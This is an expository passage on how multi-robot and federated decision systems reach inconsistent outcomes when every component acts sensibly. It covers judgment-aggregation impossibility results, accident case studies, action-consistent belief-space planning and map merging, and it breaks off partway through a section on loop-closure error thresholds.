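# How multi-robot and federated decision systems become inconsistent when every component acts sensibly

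## What it means for a system to fail without a faulty part

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work in a shared space or on a shared task. A federated system is one whose members coordinate while keeping their own data, rules or authority. Examples include the companies whose networks make up the Internet and hospitals that train a model together without pooling their records. Both kinds of system can fail because a sensor breaks or a program has a bug, but they can also fail when every member responds sensibly to the information it has. For example, two robots can block each other in a corridor, or a team of software agents can assert a contradiction. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and safety engineers have all studied such failures, mostly under different names. The smallest clear case is a vote among three robots.

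### A vote that contradicts itself

Robots A, B and C stand before a door that leads to a corridor. Their rule is to proceed if the door is open and the corridor is clear, and otherwise to wait. Each robot judges the two facts from its own camera angle and decides whether the rule tells it to proceed. The team then adopts the majority view on each question.

| | Door open? | Corridor clear? | Proceed? |
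|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot B | yes | no | no |
| Robot C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each robot's row obeys the rule, but the bottom row breaks it, since the team holds that the door is open and the corridor is clear, yet also that it should not proceed. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces this inconsistency to the majorities having different members. A and B carry the vote on the door, A and C carry the vote on the corridor, and only A belongs to both majorities. Each robot loses exactly one of the three votes, so the team holds a position that none of its members holds.

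The pattern comes from the law. Kornhauser and Sager described a three-judge court that must find a defendant liable exactly when a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it. The judges split just as the robots do. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Its general form is called the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that must take a stance on several connected questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson seems to have noticed a problem with the same structure as early as 1837.

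### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

List and Pettit proved that, within broad limits, no other rule does better than majority voting. Their result applies to a group of at least two members whose list of propositions contains at least two independent claims, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". For the robots, P is "the door is open", Q is "the corridor is clear", and "P and Q" amounts to "proceed".

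Each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The group's judgments have to meet the same standards. The rule that turns the one into the other must satisfy three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that such members could hold, including the awkward ones.
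- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members support it, so propositions with equal support must get the same verdict. In the table, "open", "clear" and "do not proceed" have two supporters each, so the team must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because completeness then requires the team to accept "closed", "blocked" and "proceed". For larger odd-sized groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts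 equal. For even-sized groups, they construct a case where "proceed" and "do not proceed" have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial of the three conditions, but weakening it does not help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List later dropped anonymity and let the rule treat different propositions differently, requiring only that it decide each proposition by the votes on that proposition and respect unanimous votes. They showed that, for a list of questions as rich as the robots', the only such rules that always give complete and consistent verdicts copy one fixed member every time.

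Combining numerical estimates can produce the same inconsistency as combining answers to yes-or-no questions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures satisfy this. The median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. Robots that pool their estimates of speed, travel time and distance would face the same problem, because distance is the product of speed and time.

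Dietrich and List's theorem for such cases applies whenever some set of three or more judgments is inconsistent but every smaller subset of it is consistent. The robots' verdicts form such a set. Any two of them are compatible, so a check that compares two at a time would find nothing wrong. The theorem's conditions resemble the earlier ones, with two additions. The rule may not favour one position over another when the group splits between the two, and a collective verdict may not change just because one more member accepts it.

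### What each way out costs

A team that has to act must therefore drop one of the conditions, and the obvious repairs differ in which one they drop.

Suppose the robots vote only on the premises and derive the decision from the results. The team finds the door open and the corridor clear, so it proceeds, overriding two of the three robots. This abandons systematicity, because the team now decides "proceed" by a different method from the other two questions. A vote on premises can even override every member. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so, yet all three employees reject the sacrifice because each thinks a different condition fails. If the robots had a third condition, such as sufficient battery life, the team could likewise proceed when every robot had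 concluded that it should wait. Someone also has to decide which questions count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

Voting on premises also rewards false reports. Suppose robot B judges that the corridor is blocked and that the team should wait, but the premise vote goes against it. If B reports the door as closed, contrary to its own judgment, the majority on the door flips and the team waits. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that accepts every consistent set of inputs and lets votes on one question influence the verdict on another can be manipulated in at least some cases. This may hardly matter for three robots with one owner and software that reports truthfully, but it can matter a good deal for a federation whose members have their own goals.

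The team could instead vote only on the conclusion. It then waits, but has no collective view on why. This is a problem when another decision depends on the reason. A supervisor who wants to get the robots moving needs to know whether to send someone to open the door or to clear the corridor. Even if the supervisor looks up the votes, they support neither errand.

The last of the usual repairs is abstention, in which the team endorses only verdicts that clear a higher bar than a simple majority and otherwise takes no position. List showed that with k questions, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. With three questions, if more than two thirds accept each verdict, fewer than one third reject it, so the three sets of dissenters together cannot include everybody. At least one member therefore accepts all three verdicts, and since that member is consistent,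 the verdicts are too. With exactly two thirds the argument fails, because the dissenters can cover the whole group, as C, B and A do in the table.

So the robots would need unanimity, which would leave them with no collective judgment on the door, the corridor or what to do. List and Pettit compare such a group to one in suspended animation. Even without completeness, a rule that decides each question separately and respects unanimity lets some fixed subset of the members determine the outcome, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to several authors. Under a unanimity rule, that subset is the whole group, and each member has a veto.

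Designers of software agents now use thresholds of this kind. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares protocols in which language-model agents settle on an answer by majority, by a 66% supermajority or by unanimity. These agents answer a single question, so the robots' contradiction cannot arise. It would return if a designer applied the 66% rule separately to three linked questions, because two robots out of three make 66.7%, which meets the threshold.

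Computer scientists who merge conflicting databases choose the consistent position that has the fewest total disagreements with the members' positions. For the robots' vote, this method produces a tie between A's, B's and C's positions, each with four disagreements. The team still needs a tie-break, so in practice one robot's view prevails.

None of these options is best everywhere. If a wrong "go" does far more harm than a wrong "wait", voting on the conclusion looks like the sensible choice for a door and a corridor, but much less so for a team that will base a dozen later decisions on its shared beliefs.

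### The terms, and a test for blame

A *component* is a part of a system that makes decisions, such as a robot, a vehicle, a network operator, a learning client or a software agent. Its *local view* is the information it has when it decides. It is *locally rational* if, given that view, it chooses well by its own goal or rule. *Global inconsistency* is a combination of beliefs, decisions or actions that violates a requirement on the whole system, such as avoiding collisions, staying within a shared limit or, in the three robots' vote, being logically consistent. A *coherence check* is a test or rule that detects or prevents global inconsistency, at design time or while the system runs.

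*Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination* (Hager and Durrant-Whyte, 1986) expresses much of this mathematically for teams of sensors. Member i receives an observation zᵢ = ηᵢ(θ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), where θ is the state of the world and the a's are the actions of members that have already moved. It then chooses an action by a decision rule, aᵢ = δᵢ(zᵢ), and counts as rational if it maximises its own expected payoff. A separate function L(θ, a₁, …, aₙ) scores the team's joint action. The definition of individual rationality does not involve L, so every member can be rational while the team does badly.

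One can test whether a failure belongs to the team or to one of its members by replacing one component at a time with a perfect reasoner that has the same inputs and role. If the failure remains whichever component is replaced, it is not due to one bad component. The failure in the vote does remain, because a perfect reasoner behind A's camera would still judge yes, yes and proceed, one behind B's would still judge yes, no and wait, and one behind C's would still judge as C did.

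A robot can be wrong about the door without being faulty. The door is either open or closed, so at least one robot has it wrong, and if C had seen an open door, the team would have agreed about the door and the contradiction would have disappeared. But the test holds inputs fixed, so changing what C saw does not count as a repair. Every camera has blind angles and some rate of error, and a camera that errs within its specified rate is not broken. If C's camera performs worse than its specification, C is faulty and the diagnosis changes.

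The replacement must also fill "the same role". A replacement that could consult the other cameras or overrule the vote would probably prevent the contradiction, but it would be a central supervisor rather than a substitute for one robot.

The test also changes only one component at a time. Suppose two robots must carry a table through the same corridor within six minutes. The long corridor takes ten minutes and the short one five, and the job fails if the robots choose different corridors. If both choose the long corridor, they miss the limit, and neither can improve the result by switching alone. Team theorists call a plan *person-by-person optimal* when no single member can improve it while the others keep to theirs. Such a plan can still be poor, as it is here, since the robots would meet the limit if they switched together. Switching together requires coordination, which neither robot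 has on its own, even if it reasons perfectly.

### Broken parts, liars and rivals

The same votes can also come from a faulty component. Suppose B's camera shows a clear corridor, but B reports it blocked because of a software bug or because an intruder has taken control of B. A perfect reasoner given the same camera image would vote yes, yes and proceed. It would then form a majority with A on all three questions, and the contradiction would disappear. The fault in this case lies in B, but the votes are identical to those cast when no component is faulty, so an investigator also needs the inputs to tell the two cases apart.

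People may confuse the robots' predicament with the FLP theorem, a famous impossibility result in computer science. The theorem concerns the consensus problem, in which computers exchange messages that can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Every computer must eventually decide on a value, no two may decide differently, and the value must be one that some computer started with. As Rocha (2025) restates the theorem in *Consensus, Inconsistency, Emergence*, no deterministic procedure can guarantee all of this if even one computer may crash. If none can crash, such a procedure exists, provided the starting values have an order. Rocha also observes that inconsistency here shows only at the level of the whole system, because each computer on its own has only decided on a value. The same is true of the robots, but they contradict themselves with every part in working order, whereas the FLP theorem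 depends on the possibility of a fault.

A conflict of interest is a different problem. Hager and Durrant-Whyte call a team "altruistic" if every member's goal is to maximise the team's score and no personal loss is defined. They call it "antagonistic" if members also have utilities of their own and cooperate only when they gain by it. The three robots form an altruistic team. They all want to go through an open door into a clear corridor and to wait otherwise, but they still contradict themselves. Two delivery firms whose robots both want the corridor first may agree on every fact. They need a bargain or a rule of priority, and pooling their judgments better would not help. Real federations often have both problems at once, which makes them harder to diagnose than these two examples suggest.

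### The same idea in systems safety

Engineers drew a similar distinction from accident reports. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) separates component failure accidents, in which a part fails to meet its requirements, from component interaction accidents, in which every part may meet its requirements but the combination is still unsafe. Her leading example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as expected. Engineers had good reason to design the onboard software to treat signals from the legs as a sign of touchdown. The software therefore shut off the descent engines too early, and the craft crashed. The legs and software both performed as specified, but no one had accounted for how the legs' movement would affect the software.

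The replacement test mostly gives the same result. A perfect reasoner whose role was to cut the engines on a touchdown signal would have cut them, but one whose role was to land the craft safely might have doubted a touchdown so early in the descent, if it had other data. The result therefore depends on how narrowly the role is defined, and it is probably fairest to define it as Leveson does, by the requirements the designers gave the component.

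Her other well-known case, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, fits less well because at least one component failed, although bad interactions had also made the ship vulnerable. It capsized off Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Leveson, drawing on an analysis by Jens Rasmussen, stresses that separate people decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, each sensibly given what they knew but unaware of the effects on the others. The undivided car deck let water run to one side. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, so a perfect captain might have sailed too. But the crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin, and a replacement who stayed awake would very likely have prevented the disaster.

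Leveson's work responds to an older, more pessimistic tradition in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, after the Three Mile Island accident, that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways ("interactive complexity") and depend closely on one another ("tight coupling"). In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which itself adds complexity. For example, in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson prefer to remove hazards, loosen the coupling between parts and add interlocks.

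Redundancy doesn't help the three robots either. A team of thirty, with ten robots holding each of the three sets of judgments, contradicts itself in the same way. Dietrich and List show that adding members does help if members err independently, have the same pattern of errors and are each more likely than not to be right on every question, though they call these assumptions very unrealistic. Under these assumptions, the chance of an inconsistent outcome under majority or median voting falls towards zero as the group grows, because the group converges on the truth and the truth is consistent. Independence is especially doubtful for software. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that agents built on language models can make highly correlated errors because they share training, receive similar prompts and influence one another,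 so many of them may converge on the same wrong answer. Such a team can be consistent but wrong, and a consistency check would not detect the error.

### Is the design the faulty part?

One could object that this only moves the blame from the robots to the voting rule, which is also part of the system. Leveson more or less says this about interaction accidents: "The problem was in the overall system design."

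This is true, and it does not take an engineer very far. A design has no local view and makes no decisions while the system runs, so it is not a component in the sense used here. One could widen the definition to include it, but then every failure would have a faulty component and the word would stop distinguishing the tampered robot from the honest vote. In Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*|

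, the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn as much as possible about all the factors involved.

Deciding to fix the design also leaves open which fix to use. List and Pettit's theorem rules out a voting rule with every desirable property, so a new rule replaces one defect with another, and someone has to choose which defect to accept. The designers must then decide where to put a coherence check, and for the robots there are at least three places. The robots could share camera images before any of them forms a judgment, which follows Williamson's proposal, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to combine evidence rather than opinions. That takes bandwidth, and members of a federation may refuse to hand over raw data. The designers could instead restrict the ballot to the premises, with the drawbacks already described. Or the team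 could compare its three verdicts with the rule just before it moves, and stop if they clash. This check takes little computation and catches the contradiction every time, but it leaves the robots at the door without a decision.

A federation has the further difficulty that nobody owns the design. Each member can repair or replace its own component, but only the members together can change the rule that connects them.

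## Two robots that plan from different observations

The three robots at the door contradicted themselves while forming a common opinion. A team can also coordinate its members' movements without forming one. In one common method, each robot works out the best plan for the whole team and then carries out its own part. Robots that plan from the same data get the same plan, so their parts fit together. If the radio link is poor, they may have to plan from different data, and their parts can then come from different plans.

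### How a robot plans for its team

Roboticists call this multi-robot belief space planning. Each robot holds a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. It derives the belief from a history, which contains the team's past actions, the robot's own observations and any observations the others have sent. The robot then goes through the possible joint actions and gives each one a score. Kundu, Rafaeli and Indelman (2024), in *Multi-Robot Communication-Aware Cooperative Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs*, define the score of a joint action a under a belief b as

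J(b, a) = E[ρ(b₀, a₀) + ρ(b₁, a₁) + … + ρ(b_L)]

Here b₀ is the current belief, b₁ to b_L are the beliefs the robot would hold after each of the next L steps, and a₀, a₁ and so on are the steps of the joint action. The reward ρ can depend on the belief itself, so a robot can earn reward by becoming less uncertain. E is the average over everything the team might observe during those steps, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each observation. The robot picks the joint action with the highest J and executes its own part.

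All the robots use the same J, so they have no conflict of interest. Their scores can still differ, because a different belief changes both the weights in the average and the future beliefs that determine the reward.

### Two good plans and a collision

Suppose robots A and B stand in front of two passages that both need searching, each too narrow for two robots. In plan 1, A goes left and B goes right. In plan 2, they swap passages. The left passage is clear, but the right one may contain rubble, a low beam, or both. Rubble is hard on A's wheels, and B can barely get under the beam. At the start, both robots assign each hazard an independent probability of one half. Plan 1 sends B right, so only the beam matters, and the plan is worth 4 with the beam and 12 without it, or 8 on average. Plan 2 sends A right, so only the rubble matters, and the plan is worth 5 with rubble and 9 without it,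 or 7 on average.

Now A sees the rubble, B sees the beam, and neither tells the other.

| | Plan 1 (A left, B right) | Plan 2 (A right, B left) |
|---|---|---|
| A's scores | 8 | 5 |
| B's scores | 4 | 7 |

A chooses plan 1 and B chooses plan 2, so both go left. Neither robot chose this joint action, (left, left), and it makes them collide.

A perfect reasoner in A's place would do the same, even if it took B's choice into account. B goes left if it has seen a beam and right if it has not, and given what A knows, the two are equally likely. Either passage therefore carries a 50% risk of collision, but if the robots miss each other, A earns 12 points by going left and only 5 by going right. By the same logic, a perfect reasoner in B's place would go left, for 9 points rather than 4, so neither robot is faulty.

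Exchanging scores would not help if the robots simply added them up, because each plan totals 12. If they exchanged observations instead, both robots would know about both hazards, value plan 1 at 4 and plan 2 at 5, and choose plan 2. A fixed rule such as "always plan 1" would also prevent the collision, but Kundu and colleagues point out that such a rule can be arbitrarily bad by either robot's own evaluation.

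Most earlier planners assume that the robots share all their data. The closest earlier method that Kundu and colleagues found allows the robots' beliefs to differ, but makes the robots communicate whenever that happens.

### Checking the choice instead of the belief

Kundu and colleagues call two robots *action-consistent* if they select the same joint action, whatever scores they give it. Their algorithm VERIFYAC lets a robot establish this without hearing from the other one. Robot A makes three calculations:

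1. A finds its own best joint action, given everything it has observed.
2. A lists every observation that B might have made since the two last shared data. For each one, A adds the observation to the history they have in common, leaves out its own private observations, and works out which joint action B would choose.
3. A lists every observation that A itself might have made, as far as B can tell, and works out what A would choose after each. This reproduces B's reasoning about A.

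If the same joint action is best in every case, A carries out its part without sending anything. B's actual observation is somewhere on A's list, so B must have chosen that joint action too. The last calculation is needed because B must also be sure what A will do. Without it, A could know that B prefers plan 1 while B didn't know what A would do.

The table below applies this to three versions of the passages. Rubble always cuts the value of plan 2 from 9 to 5, but the value of plan 1 varies. Each cell gives the winning plan and the two scores.

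| | Both robots must send data | Only A must send data | No message needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plan 1 with / without the beam | 4 / 12 | 7.5 / 8.5 | 8 / 12 |
| If A saw rubble | plan 1 (8 to 5) | plan 1 (8 to 5) | plan 1 (10 to 5) |
| If A saw no rubble | plan 2 (9 to 8) | plan 2 (9 to 8) | plan 1 (10 to 9) |
| If B saw a beam | plan 2 (7 to 4) | plan 1 (7.5 to 7) | plan 1 (8 to 7) |
| If B saw no beam | plan 1 (12 to 7) | plan 1 (8.5 to 7) | plan 1 (12 to 7) |

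In the version that needs no message, A knows about the rubble and B knows about the beam. Their beliefs and scores differ, but differences in belief are harmless as long as they don't change the action. Here, nothing either robot could have seen would change the choice, and both can work this out.

When the cases disagree, a companion algorithm called ENFORCEAC determines which robot sends data. A sends an observation if the cases for A's own observations do not all favour the plan A has chosen, because B then cannot predict A. A also sends an observation if all the cases for B favour a single plan that differs from A's. If the cases for B are mixed, A does not need to ask for data, since B will find the same problem in its own calculation and send data unprompted. The robots add whatever they send to their common history and run VERIFYAC again. The procedure always finishes, because in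 the worst case the robots share everything.

In the version where only A must send, A reports the rubble. Both robots then value plan 2 at 5 and choose plan 1 regardless of what B has seen, and A never learns about the beam. In the original version, both robots report what they saw and settle on plan 2.

The check can make the robots share data when they don't need to. If A had seen no rubble in the original version, both robots would have chosen plan 2 without sharing data, but neither could have been sure of that, so they would still have sent it.

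Agreement also does not guarantee the best plan. VERIFYAC ensures that the chosen plan is best according to each robot's current belief, but it may not be best according to their pooled data. Suppose that, in the no-message version, A sees no rubble and B sees a beam. They agree on plan 1, which is worth 8, although plan 2 is worth 9.

### The generals who never attack

Three calculations are enough, which may seem odd. If A has to consider what B thinks about A, A may also have to consider what B thinks A thinks about B, and so on. This regress has no end in the *coordinated-attack problem*, which Gray posed in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

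Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too. General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. But A does not know that it has arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, so A has to acknowledge that.

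No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose a procedure worked with k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. This means k messages would be enough. Repeating the argument eliminates every message, but then B has never heard of the plan. A procedure can therefore ensure that neither general attacks alone only if neither ever attacks.

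The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the impossibility to the combination of two facts, that coordination requires common knowledge and that some conditions make common knowledge unattainable. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages.

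The robots in the no-message version satisfy that condition. Both know the common history and the list of possible observations, so both know from the start that plan 1 wins in every case. Going one level further, to what B thinks A thinks about B, only leads back to the same four rows of the table. (Halpern and Moses show more generally that a fact is common knowledge exactly if it holds throughout a chain of situations that look alike to one member or another.)

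ENFORCEAC does not have this protection, because it relies on messages. In the version where only A must send, A might see no rubble while B sees a beam. A then reports the clear floor, assumes that B has received the report, and goes right under plan 2. If the report was lost, B goes right under plan 1 and they collide. Adding an acknowledgement would not remove the uncertainty, because the acknowledgement could also be lost, as in the two generals problem.

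Guaranteed delivery is not enough for common knowledge either. Halpern and Moses describe two computers, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after ε seconds. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge. They would reach it if every message took exactly ε seconds, or if they shared a clock and wrote the sending time in the message. Kundu and colleagues assume noiseless and instantaneous messages, which is about the strongest assumption of this kind.

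Engineers can also settle for high probability instead of certainty. According to Halpern and Moses, some procedures make it very likely that if one general attacks, the other will too, given suitable assumptions about message delivery. But when messages are unreliable, no procedure can guarantee that the other will *eventually* attack, unless neither general ever attacks.

### Searching a grid for victims

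Kundu and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulation on two robots that look for victims on a grid. Each robot observes only the cell it stands in, gets a wrong reading 25% of the time, and can move one cell north, south, east or west. The reward measures how certain the robots are about which cells contain victims. They ran ten simulations for each of three kinds of starting belief, and each run lasted 200 planning steps.

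Robots that shared nothing selected different joint actions in 87% to 90% of the steps. Robots that shared everything never did, but they sent 400 one-way messages. ENFORCEAC also produced no inconsistent choices and needed between 238 and 250 messages on average. That is a saving of about 40%. (The paper's text puts it at 40–60%, perhaps because the robots still sent about 60% of the messages.)

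The problem was less dangerous here than the 90% figure suggests. The figure includes every step at which the two joint actions differed in any way, and the reward had no penalty for collisions.

ENFORCEAC sends fewer messages than full sharing but takes more computing time, between 13 and 18 seconds per run compared with between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds. The number of observation sequences that a robot must consider grows exponentially with the number of steps since the last exchange. In the run that Kundu and colleagues plot, the robots never went more than five steps without a message.

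R-VERIFYAC relaxes the check to save more messages. It weights each case by its probability given the common history. A plan passes if, both among the cases for A and among the cases for B, its total probability is either the highest or above 1 − ε, where the user sets ε. A robot whose preferred plan passes sends no message.

If the threshold is too low, two plans can pass at once. In the original version of the passages, each plan wins with probability one half in both sets of cases. With a threshold of 0.4, both plans pass, A silently chooses plan 1, B silently chooses plan 2, and they collide as before. A threshold of one half or more prevents this because two plans cannot both have more than half of the probability.

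R-VERIFYAC also gives a silent robot the probability that the other has chosen the same plan. The formula uses only the common history, so it leaves out whatever A's own observation implies about B's. The probability could therefore be misleading when both robots are looking at the same scene.

R-ENFORCEAC is the version of the messaging algorithm that uses this relaxed check. R-ENFORCEAC-SIMP shortens the calculation by starting from a sample of the possible observations and adding more only until one plan is certain to rank first. The averages below are for runs in which every cell started at 50%.

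| | One-way messages | Inconsistent choices in 200 steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0 | 1.2 s |
| Share nothing | 0 | 179 | 1.3 s |
| ENFORCEAC | 238 | 0 | 17.8 s |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.3 | 215 | 0 | 23.1 s |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.9 | 175 | 0 ± 1 | 408.6 s |
| R-ENFORCEAC-SIMP, ε = 0.9 | 182 | 0 ± 1 | 147.2 s |

With the other two starting beliefs, ε = 0.9 led to about two inconsistent choices per run. This risk is small, and the robots send considerably fewer messages, but in the worst case shown they spend over 20 times as long computing as they do under ENFORCEAC.

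Kundu and colleagues also blocked all messages at 30 of the 200 steps without notifying the algorithms beforehand. Even full sharing then produced 21 inconsistent choices on average, and ENFORCEAC produced slightly fewer (16 ± 7).

The comparison omits a simple alternative, in which A announces its chosen plan at every step and B always follows it. The robots would send 200 messages, compute very little and never choose differently. But they would ignore B's observations, so in the passages B would drive under the beam it had just seen. ENFORCEAC uses more messages and computing to find a plan that both robots have reason to choose. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much the follower tends to know that the leader does not.

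### Recorded data from real robots

The results are much weaker on data from real machines. Kundu and colleagues used recordings from DJI Robomasters, small wheeled robots with cameras and a LiDAR sensor. The robots map an indoor space while working out their own positions in it. The team ran 30 simulations on the recorded data and tested only R-ENFORCEAC. Camera measurements vary continuously, so the algorithm cannot list every possible observation. It draws random samples instead, ten in the case the paper illustrates. The objective mostly rewards certainty about where the robots end up.

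| | Rounds of communication | Visual measurements sent | Inconsistent planning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 24.0 | 448 | 0% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.2 | 15.5 | 367 | 24% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.75 | 14.3 | 349 | 25% |
| R-ENFORCEAC, ε = 0.9 | 13.8 | 342 | 31% |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | 38% |

At the strictest setting, the robots sent 82% as much data as under full sharing and still chose differently in about a quarter of the sessions. Their final scores, from the two robots' perspectives, were 9.4 and 8.4, which is worse than the 12.6 and 12.7 with full sharing but better than the 5.6 and 6.1 with no sharing.

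With exact probabilities, the 24% should have been zero. At ε = 0.2, a plan passes only if it ranks first or has more than 80% of the probability, so two different plans cannot both pass. The inconsistencies therefore presumably come from the approximations. Two robots that estimate the probabilities from different small samples can easily rank the plans differently, and each then stays silent because it believes its own plan has passed. The theorem assumes that both robots compute the same totals, which sampling does not ensure.

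### What the robots must already share

VERIFYAC lets robots act on different observations because they share nearly everything else. A can only reconstruct B's choice if it has models of how B's sensors behave, how B updates its belief and how B scores plans, along with a record of what both robots have done so far. That is a reasonable requirement for two identical machines with one owner, though a software update on one of them could break the match. The members of a federation may not want to reveal their sensors or goals to each other. Kundu and colleagues also note that two robots that represent beliefs as sets of random samples can end up with different beliefs after identical histories, a case they leave to future work.

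The algorithms and guarantees also cover only two robots. Consistency itself would be easy to extend, since if A and B choose the same joint action and so do B and C, all three agree. Keeping track of what each robot might know would be difficult, because A would have to consider everything B might have seen and everything B might have heard from C, and each pair of robots would have a different history in common.

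Finally, "left passage" has to mean the same passage to both robots. In the runs on recorded data, each robot planned only with landmarks already in the shared data, because the method requires both robots' beliefs to be about the same things. Robots that have mapped a building separately must first fuse their estimates and establish which of their landmarks are the same.

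## Robot teams that merge their maps

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building must map it and work out its own position on the map at the same time, a problem called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). The robot measures everything from the point where it started, so a second robot that starts elsewhere produces a map with a different origin. To join the maps, the team must work out how the two origins relate, and it can get this wrong even when every robot measures as well as its sensors allow.

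### How two maps become one

Many systems store a map as a graph of poses, called a pose graph, where each pose is a position and a heading. The robot links each pose to the next by odometry, its estimate of its own movement, and adds a link called a loop closure whenever it recognises a place it has visited before. Two robots that have seen the same place can add a link between their graphs. Software then looks for the poses that make all the measurements most likely, usually by solving a weighted least-squares problem.

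Least squares fits the map to every link at once, so one false link can distort the whole map. Within one robot's map, odometry offers some protection. If a robot seems to recognise a room that its odometry places 200 m away, it can dismiss the match. *Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging* (Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues, 2018) points out that two robots that started in unknown places have no odometry connecting them. They can only check the links between their maps against one another.

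### A triangle that does not close

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a corridor that runs east. B is 10 m east of A, and C is 5 m east of B. Each robot measures the position of one other robot, and the specification allows an error of 0.5 m. A places B 10.3 m to the east, B places C 5.3 m to the east, and C places A 14.7 m to the west. Each measurement is off by 0.3 m, which is within the specification. But the team now has two positions for C that differ by 0.9 m: 15.6 m east of A if it adds the first two measurements, and 14.7 m if it uses the third.

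These three measurements contradict each other, although any two of them can be combined into a consistent map. No robot is at fault, because a perfect reasoner with the same sensor would report the same distance.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, states the exact test for such networks, which comes from established work on group synchronization. Let gᵢⱼ be the transformation that converts robot j's coordinates into robot i's. The measurements fit a single map if each robot has a transformation hᵢ from the common map into its own coordinates such that gᵢⱼ = hᵢhⱼ⁻¹. Such transformations exist exactly when the measurements around every loop compose to the identity, the transformation that changes nothing. One direction of the proof is a cancellation:

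g_AB g_BC g_CA = h_A h_B⁻¹ h_B h_C⁻¹ h_C h_A⁻¹ = identity

In the corridor, composing transformations means adding them, and the identity is zero. For robots that turn, the transformations include rotations, and a one-degree heading error shifts the estimated position of a landmark 50 m away by almost 0.9 m. The test also works outside geometry. In Heng's example, three software agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. One of them converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, so a length of 1 m becomes 1.016 m when converted back to metres.

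A large team has far too many loops to test one by one, but it doesn't need to. The other direction of the proof supplies a shortcut:

1. Choose just enough measurements to connect the robots without forming a loop. This is a spanning tree.
2. Fix one robot's position and work out all the others along the tree.
3. Compare each remaining measurement with the positions of the two robots it connects.

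If every comparison succeeds, all the measurements fit one map, so every loop closes. A tree that connects n robots uses n − 1 measurements. If |V| robots form c groups with no measurements between them, |E| − |V| + c of the |E| measurements are left to check, one for each independent loop. Six robots that have all measured one another have 15 measurements and 197 loops, but need only 10 checks. The running time grows in proportion to |V| + |E|.

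The triangle has one independent loop, so it needs one check. Without C's measurement of A, there would be no loop and the team could not have noticed any error. The measurements can be wrong even if the loop closes, because errors such as 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6 m cancel. If the loop does not close, the team cannot tell from that alone which measurement is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to matching landmarks. Suppose robot A matches its first door to one of B's, B matches that door to one of C's, and C matches it to A's second door. Merging the maps would then force A to treat two of its own doors as one. *Distributed Multi-view Matching in Networks with Limited Communications* (2011) describes an algorithm that removes such contradictions by deleting matches before the merger. In one of its examples, a contradiction contained two false matches, and deleting one resolved it without the algorithm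 having to find the other.

### How large a gap is too large?

Measurements contain noise, so real loops almost never close exactly. The test must therefore check whether the gap is larger than noise would explain.

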